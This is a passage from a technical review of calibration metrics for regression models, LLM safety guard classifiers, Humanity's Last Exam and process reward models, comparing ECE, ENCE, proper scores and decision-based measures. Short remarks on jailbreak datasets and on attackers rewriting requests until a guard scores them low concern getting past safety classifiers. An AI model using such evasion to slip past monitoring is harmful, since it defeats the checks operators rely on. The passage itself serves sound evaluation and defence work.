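The simulation also differs from a calibrated system because it draws predictions around the true values. If all stopping distances lie between 20 and 60 m, a prediction of 65 m must be too high. The simulated error bars are right on average, but a user who knew the usual range could still improve the predictions. The tests with planted faults therefore support using ENCE as a sensitive check on the size of error bars, but they don't show that it is better than NLL or CRPS for comparing whole systems.

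### The case for the calibration score

*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller comparison, came to a different preference. It compared four metrics: NLL, the calibration score and two that check whether the system is less certain where its errors are larger. One of these, the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), removes the most uncertain predictions first and measures how far the average error of the rest is from what sorting by actual error would achieve. The other is the Spearman correlation between stated uncertainty and absolute error. Both use the error bars only to rank predictions, so doubling every error bar changes neither metric.

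Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues created four synthetic datasets: one with constant noise, one with varying noise, one with two equally likely outcomes for each input, and one with a gap in the training data. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble and an energy-based model, which can represent several likely outcomes. They also varied the size of one dataset's test set from 8 to 65,536 cases to measure how stable the metrics were. The calibration score stabilized with the fewest cases, and all four metrics were stable above about 1,000 cases, which is consistent with Wibbeke and colleagues' minimum.

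Sorting errors isn't enough, as the data with two likely outcomes show. The ensemble predicted the average of the two outcomes with a wide error bar, but that average almost never occurred.

| Forecast | AUSE | Calibration score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.0229 | 0.81 |
| Energy-based model | 0.582 | 0.0018 | −0.65 |

The ensemble has an almost perfect AUSE, but its calibration score and NLL show that it got the distribution wrong. These two metrics can also disagree with each other. On the dataset with a gap in the training data, the ensemble had the better calibration score (0.0145 against 0.0298), but the energy-based model had the better NLL (31.2 against 36.4). Both models failed badly, since the true distribution had an NLL of −1.6.

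Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues prefer the calibration score because it is stable and has a clear best value of 0, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show how wrong the predictions can be. In their test on stereo images, a network estimated the horizontal shift between matching points in two camera images, which determines how far away an object is. As the researchers added noise to the images, the average error grew from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, but the calibration score improved from 0.27 to 0.17. An operator who looked only at the calibration score would think the system worked better on noisier images. One possible reason for the improved score is that the network's distributions were too wide for clean images and fitted the larger errors better.

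The paper's advice against the Spearman correlation is based on doubtful numbers. On the data with varying noise, the correlation between the true standard deviation and the absolute error should be about 0.5 if inputs are spread evenly. The paper reports 0.03, even for the true distribution, which suggests a mistake in the calculation.

The two studies conflict less directly than their recommendations suggest. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues did not test ENCE or CWC, and they valued metrics that stay stable across test-set sizes, while Wibbeke and colleagues valued metrics that respond strongly to small faults. A metric that pools all cases is usually more stable, but it also misses errors that cancel out, as the calibration score did in the example with error bars of 1 m and 4 m.

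### How ENCE depends on the number of bins

Wibbeke and colleagues describe ENCE as free of hyperparameters, but the evaluator still has to choose the number of bins. Pernot (2023), in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics*, showed that for a calibrated system, ENCE grows with the square root of that number. The cause is sampling error, as it is for ECE. For B equal-count bins, N cases and normal errors, the expected ENCE of a perfectly calibrated system is about

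0.56 · √(B / N)

With 5,000 cases and 36 bins, this gives 0.048, which matches the 5% in Pernot's simulation. With ten bins, it gives 0.08 for 500 cases and 0.056 for 1,000. The recommended minimum of 500 to 1,000 cases is therefore enough to reveal error bars that are wrong by well over 10%, but reducing the noise to 0.02 takes about 8,000 cases. With 164 cases, the size of the smallest real dataset, noise alone produces an ENCE of about 0.14. That is more than the 0.11 that shrinking every error bar by 10% would produce on unlimited data.

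When error bars are badly wrong in one direction, the number of bins hardly affects ENCE, because the differences in most bins have the same sign. Noise therefore inflates ENCE mainly after recalibration, so ENCE, like ECE, tends to understate the improvement. Wibbeke and colleagues saw no substantial change in the metrics' behaviour with 7, 10 or 15 bins, but they only compared values of the same metric computed with the same number of bins.

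Pernot's remedy is to calculate ENCE for several numbers of bins, plot the results against the square root of the number of bins, and fit a straight line. The line's value at zero bins estimates the error without the noise, and if its 95% confidence interval includes 0, the data are consistent with calibration. For 13,885 predictions of molecular energies, an earlier study reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. The fitted line gave 1.9%, still significantly above zero. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) adds that each bin should hold at least 30 cases and that the fit should exclude the smallest numbers of bins, because the results there can depart from a straight line.

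In the molecular data, the departure came from a few very large errors among the most uncertain predictions. When there were few bins, the bin containing these errors raised the whole average. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which compares methods for analysing optical pulse signals, used 15 bins throughout and repeated Pernot's warnings about outliers and the number of bins.

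ENCE also doesn't depend on which error belongs to which error bar within a bin. Suppose a bin holds two predictions, one with a stated standard deviation of 1 m and an error of 3 m, and the other with a stated standard deviation of 3 m and an error of 1 m. RMV and RMSE are equal, so the bin shows no calibration error, although the first error is three times its error bar. Pernot therefore prefers z-scores, which divide each error by its own standard deviation. Their mean square should be 1, and here it is 4.6. Shrinking correct error bars by 10% raises the mean square from 1 to 1.23, which with 1,000 cases and normal errors is about five standard deviations above 1. Because the target is known in advance, an evaluator can test whether the mean square differs from it, and can repeat the test in separate bins so that error bars that are too narrow in some bins don't cancel out ones that are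 too wide in others.

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, studied heavy tails, where a few errors or error bars are much larger than the rest. Several of nine published sets of chemical and materials predictions had them. He simulated calibrated datasets of 5,000 cases. When the tails were heavy, comparing RMV with RMSE over all cases made the error bars look too large on average. This is the dangerous direction of error, because an operator might then shrink error bars that were already right. The mean squared z-score was reliable except in the most extreme simulations. Pernot expects ENCE to have the same problem as the RMV comparison, because it makes that comparison in each bin. Wibbeke and colleagues' benchmark provides little evidence on this, because they removed outliers from their datasets and used normal errors for the planted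 faults.

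## What do the metrics show about language models and safety classifiers?

A language model outputs text, so an evaluator has to get a probability from it before measuring its calibration. There are three common methods.

One is to read token probabilities. Before it writes each word or part of a word (a token), the model computes a score z for every token it could write. Guard models, which classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, usually answer with a single label word. The evaluator converts the scores of the two possible labels to a probability:

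P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / ( e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe) )

This formula ignores all words other than "safe" and "unsafe". If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.06 and "safe" 0.02, the result is 0.75, even though the model would most likely have written something else. The method also needs the scores. *CorrectGuard* (2026) left some methods out of its calibration results because standard interfaces to language models generally don't provide them.

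Another method, which works with any model, is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026) cautions that the percentage may partly reflect how the evaluator worded the request.

The evaluator can also ask the model the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree as the probability. If 12 of 16 answers are "unsafe", the probability is 0.75. With 16 answers, the standard error can be as large as 0.125, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain.

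The three methods can give different probabilities for the same question, so a calibration score describes a model and an extraction method together. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons in writing first. The label-only guard had an ECE of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the token probabilities were 0 or 1, probably because the written reasoning had determined the verdict. When the threshold allowed only 1% false alarms, this guard kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful content it catches). Repeating the reasoning several times and counting the verdicts might give a more useful probability.

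### The first systematic test of guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 datasets. It computed ECE from token probabilities, using 15 equal-width bins. For the six guards that can classify prompts, average ECE over seven prompt datasets ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (Llama Guard). For all nine guards, average ECE over four response datasets ranged from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0%. Most guards were overconfident, with many predictions above 90% confidence, but MD-Judge and the two Aegis guards were not.

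These averages are flawed because two of the seven prompt datasets, with 100 and 239 prompts, contain only harmful requests. As with grouping by true class, even a perfectly calibrated guard can have a high ECE on such data, and a guard that calls everything harmful with full confidence has an ECE of 0. The table compares Liu and colleagues' averages with averages over the five datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts. It also shows the effect of contextual calibration, one of the three recalibration methods they tried.

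| Guard model | All seven: original | All seven: recalibrated | Five mixed: original | Five mixed: recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 25.8% | 19.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.0% | 20.7% | 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 15.4% | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 21.7% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 21.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 24.1% | 18.1% | 33.7% |

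On the mixed datasets, Aegis Permissive rather than WildGuard has the lowest ECE. Liu and colleagues concluded that contextual calibration works well for prompts because it lowered the seven-dataset average for five of the six guards, but it helped only two on the mixed datasets.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. The evaluator gives the guard a blank prompt to get a baseline probability for each label, then divides the label probabilities for each real prompt by these baselines and rescales the results to add up to 1. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, which raises a 1% probability of "unsafe" to 67%. Contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE on the 239 harmful prompts from 6.3% to 0.1% but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe.

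Batch calibration, another of the three methods, corrects for the guard's average prediction over unlabelled prompts. It raised WildGuard's ECE on the 239 harmful prompts to 30.6% because it treats a high average as bias even when every prompt is harmful.

Liu and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on XSTest, one of the mixed datasets. On the other four, it lowered average ECE by 0.5 to 1.4 points for three guards, left it unchanged for Llama Guard 3, and raised it for both Aegis guards. For responses, it lowered average ECE for eight of the nine guards.

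On 602 cases with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, the guards' ECE ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% for prompts and from 12.1% to 30.8% for responses. The prompts are presumably all harmful, so their ECE reflects both calibration and missed attacks. WildGuard is an exception to the general pattern of overconfidence. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.8%, which means it caught 87% of the prompts if every prompt was harmful. The 13% it missed can add at most 13 points to its ECE of 34.9%, so most of the rest must come from underconfidence on attacks that it caught.

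Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the responses. One guard had an ECE of 3.0% on 62 responses from Qwen and 30.1% on 45 responses from Solar. Even a perfectly calibrated guard with confidences near 0.9 would have an average ECE of about 8% on 45 responses spread over five bins, so smaller differences between groups may be noise.

### Newer guard models

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 safety classifiers, including their own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of a text and compares how well its model fills them in when told that the text is safe and when told that it is unsafe. This method separated safe from unsafe text better than using the probability that the same model weights gave to the label. Its average AUPRC, a measure of ranking, was 0.916 on five datasets, compared with 0.889 for the label probability.

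One of the seven datasets, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts with alarming words, so guards that rarely flag prompts look well calibrated on it. The third column excludes PHTest. Lek and colleagues' definition of ECE doesn't specify the number of bins.

| Guard model | Average ECE | ECE without PHTest | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 7.7% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 9.8% | 0.47 |
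| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 8.8% | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 13.7% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 12.2% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 25.8% | 19.2% | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard is best in every column, but Llama Guard 3 drops from second of the 13 guards to fifth when PHTest is excluded. Llama Guard 4 is seventh by ECE and last by logarithmic score. A guard that always assigned 50% to each label would have a logarithmic score of 0.69. Llama Guard 4 does much worse, so it must sometimes assign the correct label an extremely low probability. If it assigned the correct label a probability of one in ten million in 10% of cases, those cases alone would add 1.6 to its average score.

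ECE values from different studies aren't comparable, even for the same guard and dataset. On the same three prompt datasets, Liu and colleagues measured ECEs of 13.9%, 14.5% and 13.9% for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues measured 7.1%, 7.7% and 7.7%. Differences in the instructions given to the guard or in data preparation could explain the gap.

Training can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text, which cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40% on BeaverTails, a dataset of responses. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of 22.9%.

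Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, *ProbGuard*, to estimate risk while a model is still writing. After 5 to 20 tokens, they generated 16 continuations, and a second model judged which were unsafe. ProbGuard learned to predict the share judged unsafe. With ten equal-width bins and 1,000 prompts, its ECE for one model was 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best existing guard. The comparison favours ProbGuard because the other guards weren't trained to predict this share. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, ProbGuard learns them, and the test won't reveal them because it uses the same judge.

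### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) tests models on 2,500 difficult academic questions. It asks for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100% on each question, and reports RMS calibration error alongside accuracy. This error is the L2 form of calibration error with equal-count bins, as the formula and code in *AssertBench* (2025) show. *AssertBench* puts 50 answers in each bin, while Scale AI, which runs the exam's leaderboard, uses the original code's default settings. At the error levels below, changing the bin size from 50 to 100 would typically change the result by less than a point.

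A wiki article, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives Scale AI's figures as of 18 February 2026. The last column, added for this report, shows the approximate error a model with the same accuracy would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 66% |
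| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 96% |

The more accurate models have lower calibration errors, but they aren't necessarily better at recognising their mistakes, because higher accuracy alone reduces an overconfident model's calibration error. Gemini is the most accurate model in the table, yet its calibration error is only 4 points below that of a model that is always certain. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro, the gap is about 20 points.

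By August 2026, the highest accuracy listed by Artificial Analysis was 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5. A model with that accuracy would have a calibration error of about 45%, lower than any in the table, even if it always stated 100% confidence.

Wrong answers in the key can make models look more overconfident than they are. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, cited in the wiki article, suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that answers 90% of such questions correctly, with 90% confidence, would score only about 63% against a key with 30% wrong answers, leaving a 27-point gap between its confidence and its measured accuracy. *HLE-Verified* (2026) therefore measured accuracy and calibration error for eight frontier models on both the original and a corrected answer key, with five runs per question.

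The exam's creators said that high calibration error indicates hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that a model could invent every answer and still have zero calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time. A model that was always right but always stated 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100%.

*ConfidenceBench* used the Brier score instead, for 15 frontier models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model did not have the best Brier score, and several models did worse than random guessing with confidence set to the true chance of being right. With four options, that baseline scores 0.19, which is better than the 0.36 for a model that is right 60% of the time but always assigns 95% confidence. Two models beat the human tester, though a single person is a weak benchmark.

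### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a language model's reasoning. Developers often interpret the score as the probability that the model will reach the right answer from that step. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) checked this by letting six language models continue many times from the same partial solution and counting how often they succeeded.

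The scores were too high, especially for weaker language models and harder problems. For the main reward model, ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on the 500 problems in MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on 60 harder competition problems from AIME.

This matters when an operator uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes

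N = log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

attempts. If the reward model states 0.9 when the true probability is 0.3, the operator generates 2 solutions instead of 13, and the chance of at least one success is only 51%. In Park and colleagues' experiment with the smallest language model on MATH500, the original scores led to about one solution per problem and an accuracy of 23%. After recalibration, the system generated about 41 per problem and reached 46%, close to the 48% it achieved with 64 solutions for every problem.

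Recalibrating the reward model by fine-tuning it on 500 training problems lowered ECE to 0.09–0.15 on MATH500 and 0.004–0.10 on AIME. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning often failed on AIME because they apply the same correction to every problem with the same score.

The error of 0.004 is weak evidence of good calibration because the language model solves only 0.4% of AIME problems on the first try, so scores near zero are nearly always right. When Park and colleagues gave every bin equal weight, the model's error was 0.13.

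For two language models on MATH500, recalibration improved ECE but worsened the equally weighted version. This may be a mistake in the table, because the two metrics are identical to four decimals for all six models before recalibration, which is unlikely unless every score fell in a single bin.

### When harmful requests are rare

Safety datasets contain a far higher share of harmful cases than most operators would see in use. In the datasets Liu and colleagues used, 13% to 100% of the prompts were harmful.

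Suppose a guard assigns a 0.99 probability of harm to 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and 0.01 to the rest. On a test set that is half harmful, it is perfectly calibrated. If only 1% of requests in deployment are harmful, half of those scored 0.99 are harmless, because there are 99 times as many harmless requests. ECE is still only 0.019 because few requests get the high score, so ECE makes the high scores look much more reliable than they are.

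The Brier and logarithmic scores mislead in the opposite direction, making this guard look useless although it catches 99% of harmful requests. It scores 0.0099 and 0.056, exactly the same as a system that assigns a probability of 0.01 to every request and detects nothing. The Balanced Brier Score doesn't help, because true probabilities no longer get the best expected score.

An operator who knows how common harm is can correct the probabilities without retraining the guard:

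new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in use / odds of harm in the test)

Here a score of 0.99 has odds of 99, and multiplying by 1/99 gives corrected odds of 1, or a probability of 0.5. This correction works only if harmful and harmless requests each look the same in use as in the test. LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes the two classes are equally common, so its probabilities may need this correction.

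### When reviewers disagree about what is harmful

Evaluators often label a request by majority vote, even when reviewers disagree. ECE then favours overconfident guards, as the example with seven in ten reviewers showed. Proper scores have the same problem, because a guard scores best by predicting the majority label with certainty.

*Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* changes one term of ECE. In each bin, it compares the mean stated probability with the mean probability label, which could be the share of reviewers who called each request harmful:

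SMECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |mean stated probability in b − mean label in b|

In a simulation with 5,000 cases and ten equal-width bins, a model that always stated the true probability had an ECE of 0.116, while an overconfident one had 0.040. Their SMECE values were 0 and 0.076, which correctly ranks the first model as better calibrated. More data didn't lower the first model's ECE, which stayed at 0.115 with anywhere from 500 to 10,000 cases.

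The problem comes from the labels, because the simulation counted every case with a true probability of at least 50% as positive. According to the paper, ECE would approach zero if each label were drawn at random according to the true probability. So an evaluator can also fix the problem by using one randomly chosen reviewer's verdict as the label for each request. This adds noise, so SMECE is better when several verdicts are available.

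*SMECE* used no real reviewers, but Huang et al. and Park et al. effectively use the same formula, with the share of unsafe or successful continuations as the label. Errors within a bin can still cancel out in SMECE. If the reviewers all make the same mistake, a guard that also makes it will score well.

### When users send different prompts

A classifier's ECE may be low on a test set but rise when users send other kinds of prompts. In Liu and colleagues' results, WildGuard's ECE was 5.0% on XSTest and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. A classifier's errors may also depend on text it isn't supposed to judge. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, in 250 pairs. WildGuard's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on the responses was 31 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts, and Qwen3Guard's was 42 points higher. Calibration on responses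 can therefore change when only the prompts change.

Ranking metrics can hide this problem. *CorrectGuard* trains a second model to predict whether a guard's verdict is right and tests it on datasets it wasn't trained on. AUROC (the same measure as AUC) stayed high for all of these models, but the best ECE was 0.206. An operator can still use such a model to send the least certain 5% of verdicts to human reviewers, because this depends only on how the verdicts are ranked, but can't rely on its stated probabilities to accept every verdict above 0.9.

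Attackers make the shift worse because they can rewrite a request until it gets a low score. Low-scoring requests are then harmful more often than in the test set, so a calibration metric computed on that set understates the risk. Recalibrating on data that resembles current traffic helps. When Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on 100 examples from the same source as the test data, ECE fell more than when they fitted it on XSTest.

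## How should an evaluator choose and report a calibration metric?

An evaluator should start from the decision that depends on the stated probability. Suppose an operator can either answer a request directly or send it to a human reviewer, who stops it if it is harmful. Reviewing a harmless request is a false alarm and costs 1 unit. Answering a harmful request costs 99 units. If the true probability of harm is q, answering costs 99q on average and reviewing costs 1 − q. Reviewing is cheaper when

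99q > 1 − q, which means q > 0.01

The operator should therefore review every request whose probability of harm is above 0.01. With other costs, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs.

A wrong probability costs the operator something only if it leads to the wrong action:

| Stated | True | Gap | Operator's action | Cost of that action | Cost of the best action | Extra cost |
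|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.015 | Answer | 1.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Review | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

If the two errors are equally common, ECE gives the harmless one 20 times the weight of the one that causes a false alarm on each request it affects.

When the stated probability and the true probability q are on opposite sides of the 0.01 threshold, the extra loss is 100·|q − 0.01|. For a given q, this loss doesn't depend on the size of the calibration gap. If q is 0.02, stating 0.009 adds as much loss as stating 0.0001.

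Doctors already set thresholds this way. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated. Clinicians in different countries preferred thresholds from 5% to 40%. An operator who can't decide exactly how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm can likewise give a range. If it is 49 to 199 times as bad, the threshold is between 0.02 and 0.005.

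### Metrics built on decisions

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure miscalibration by how much the user's average payoff would rise if every stated probability were replaced by the true frequency. In their example, a forecaster announces a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half, while the true frequencies are 20% and 80%, respectively. ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50% would gain nothing from corrected forecasts, because their decisions would stay the same. Someone with a threshold of 30% would gain, because they currently carry an umbrella on days when the chance of rain is only 20%.

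Utility calibration, which Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025) propose in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, asks whether the user can predict their own payoff. Let u be the payoff that the user actually receives and v the payoff they would expect if the stated probabilities were right. The metric is the largest average discrepancy over any range I of expected payoffs:

UC = max over I of | E[ (u − v) · 1(v in I) ] |

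The factor 1(v in I) is 1 when the expected payoff falls in the range and 0 otherwise, so a discrepancy that affects few cases counts for less.

In the review example, the operator who sees 0.005 expects a loss of 99 × 0.005 = 0.495 from answering, but the actual loss is 1.98. The operator who sees 0.6 expects a loss of 0.4 from reviewing, but the actual loss is 0.1. The discrepancies are 1.485 and 0.3, so the error near the threshold now counts about five times as much as the error at 0.6. The error at 0.6 still counts because the operator's budget for false alarms is wrong, even though the action is right. Hegazy and colleagues count such errors deliberately because they want users to know what outcome to expect, whether or not a better action exists.

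Grouping cases by expected payoff can hide errors. An operator expects a loss of 0.495 both from answering a request scored 0.005 and from reviewing one scored 0.505. If the classifier understates harm at both scores, the loss is higher than expected for answering and lower for reviewing, so the two errors partly cancel. An evaluator can avoid this by computing the metric separately for answered and reviewed requests.

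Utility calibration needs no fixed bins, and the number of cases required to estimate it for one payoff function doesn't grow with the number of classes. Hegazy and colleagues used it to compare five recalibration methods on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Lower is better in every column:

| Method | Brier score | Class-wise ECE | Top-class ECE | Utility calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
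| None | 0.225 | 0.00025 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 0.00014 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 0.00011 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.00015 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.00016 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Patching | 0.216 | 0.00016 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

No method is best in every column. Patching, their own method, repeatedly finds the largest utility calibration error and corrects it, so its lead in the last column is unsurprising. They also drew 1,500 payoff functions at random from each of two families, one where the payoff depended on which class occurred and one where it depended on how highly the classifier had ranked that class. Vector scaling was the best of the five methods for payoffs based on rank and the worst for payoffs based on the class. A developer who picks a method because it works well for ranking search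 results could therefore pick the wrong one for triage.

### Net benefit

Net benefit, a measure from medicine, scores the actions directly. With threshold t and N requests, of which the operator reviews some, it is

net benefit = (harmful requests reviewed / N) − (harmless requests reviewed / N) · t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 0.01, the last factor is 1/99, so 99 false alarms cancel out the benefit of catching one harmful request. Reviewing nothing has a net benefit of 0. Decision curve analysis plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the values for reviewing everything and reviewing nothing, so readers who weigh false alarms against missed harmful requests differently can find the result at their own threshold.

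An evaluator can compute net benefit without bins or an estimate of the calibration curve. But net benefit depends on discrimination as well as calibration, so a low value doesn't show which is poor. To find out, they can recalibrate the classifier on separate data and measure how much its net benefit rises at the same threshold.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to show that a model is useful for decisions. Dividing all of the ovarian model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but no patient would reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery.

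### When the users' decisions are unknown

A company that supplies a guard model to many operators can't know all their thresholds, so it needs a metric that protects users who weigh errors differently.

*U-Calibration* (2023) addresses this problem by measuring the most that users could lose in any decision task by trusting the forecasts instead of one fixed probability. This standard is too lenient to establish calibration. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who states 0.25 for events that never happen and 0.75 for events that always do. No user would do better with a constant forecast of 0.5, so the error is zero. Yet an operator who reviews every request scored above 0.1 would needlessly review all those scored 0.25.

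Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss instead compares the forecasts with their recalibrated versions and takes the largest loss over all tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. It lies between the square of the true L1 calibration error and twice that error. Without further assumptions, an evaluator cannot reliably estimate either quantity from a finite test set, because each stated probability may occur only once. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated system that states probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Its true loss is zero, but its measured loss is at least 1/9 however large the test set is.

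Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose cutoff calibration error, which an evaluator can estimate. It is the largest total discrepancy between outcomes and stated probabilities in any range of stated probability, divided by the number of predictions in the whole test set. To compute it, an evaluator can:

1. Sort the predictions by stated probability.
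2. Keep a running total of outcome minus stated probability, adding tied predictions together.
3. Subtract the lowest value of the total, including its starting value of 0, from the highest.
4. Divide by the number of predictions.

On Nixon and colleagues' set of 450 wrong and 550 right predictions, this gives 0.234, whereas ECE with ten equal-width bins gives 0.003.

Cutoff calibration error also limits how much a user could gain by switching to another threshold on the same scores. Rossellini and colleagues prove that the switch could reduce expected loss by at most twice the cutoff error. The true L1 error gives a stronger guarantee, since it limits the gain from any rule that uses the scores, but it is much harder to estimate. The distance from calibration gives neither guarantee. Suppose three quarters of requests are harmful, and a classifier gives each harmful request a probability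 of harm just below 0.75 and each harmless one a probability just above 0.75. It is very close to a calibrated classifier that always gives 0.75, but an operator with a threshold of 0.75 would get every decision wrong.

Bairaktari and colleagues object that comparing a user only with monotone adjustments, which keep the order of the scores, misses systematic over- or underconfidence. That seems too strong, because temperature scaling corrects both and keeps the order. The restriction matters when the calibration curve falls. For example, if attackers find a way to get very low scores, the best rule may be to review requests with high or very low scores and answer those in between, which a single threshold cannot do.

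These guarantees are weak for an operator with a low threshold. Rossellini and colleagues scale the two costs to add up to 1, but in the review example they add up to 100. A true L1 error of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the extra cost is at most that of 1 false alarm per request. If 1% of requests are harmful, answering all of them without a classifier costs 0.99 per request on the same scale. An ECE target of 0.01 may be reasonable for a user with a threshold of 0.5, but it guarantees almost nothing about decisions at a threshold of 0.01.

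Another solution is to change how users act. Bairaktari and colleagues show that users who round the stated probabilities down to fixed steps before deciding can gain at most twice the ECE of the rounded probabilities by switching from one action to another. The best number of steps for this metric grows with the cube root of the test set's size. For 20,000 cases the cube root is about 27, and 27 steps would each be about 0.037 wide. An operator with a threshold of 0.01 would then treat every score below 0.037 as 0 and answer all those requests. The guarantee doesn't count the information lost in rounding, so it is little help here. Bairaktari and colleagues also propose a new metric, soft-binned calibration decision loss, which can be estimated more accurately, but its guarantee still applies only to users who follow a prescribed rule for turning probabilities into actions.

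A supplier who doesn't know its users should report cutoff calibration error and publish the calibration curve, so that each operator can check calibration near their own threshold. An operator who knows the costs of errors should use them to choose a metric.

### What published guidance recommends

The published guidance comes from reviews and medical research. Lane's review, the broadest, sorts 82 metrics into four families for classifiers and one for object detectors, and tabulates each metric's advantages and disadvantages. An evaluator can use it to find a metric or check what a metric's name means. For a guided choice, Lane refers to the flow chart in Metrics Reloaded, a framework that a large group of experts developed for image analysis. The flow chart leads from features of the problem to a metric, but covers only a few better-known metrics.

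*Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026), written for manufacturers and clinicians who use optical pulse signals, recommends that evaluators consider how people will use the predictions. If a doctor makes a diagnosis from one measurement, the reliability of the predicted probability for that measurement matters more than average reliability over the test set. According to the guide, no robust metric exists for single predictions, so it recommends checking bins and subgroups, such as recordings with poor signal quality, and using reliability diagrams to find local errors.

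The guide also warns against uncertainty calibration error for classification, which differs from the regression metric of the same name. The classification metric compares the error rate with the normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the system spreads its probabilities. A calibrated two-class system with a confidence of 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time, but its normalised entropy is 0.47, so the metric gives an error of 0.37.

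None of the six classification metrics in the guide's summary table accounts for how serious a mistake is. The guide's final advice is to choose the method with the best trade-off between reliability in bins or subgroups and predictive performance. An evaluator who hasn't decided beforehand how to weigh the two could justify almost any choice afterwards.

The clinical guidance from Van Calster and colleagues is closer to what a safety evaluator needs. It assesses 32 measures by two criteria: whether the true probabilities get the best expected score, and whether the measure either leaves costs out entirely or includes them properly. Seventeen meet both criteria, and only the F1 score meets neither. The guidance treats four items as essential:

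- AUROC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a plot of the stated probabilities for cases with and without the event

For calibration, the guidance recommends a plot rather than a single number like ECE, so readers can see where the errors are. It also advises setting the threshold according to the consequences of each kind of mistake, rather than choosing the value that maximises a statistic.

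These documents are not AI safety standards. An evaluator who has to comply with a standard should check whether it requires a particular metric, binning rule or pass mark before writing the evaluation plan.

### A plan for a harm classifier

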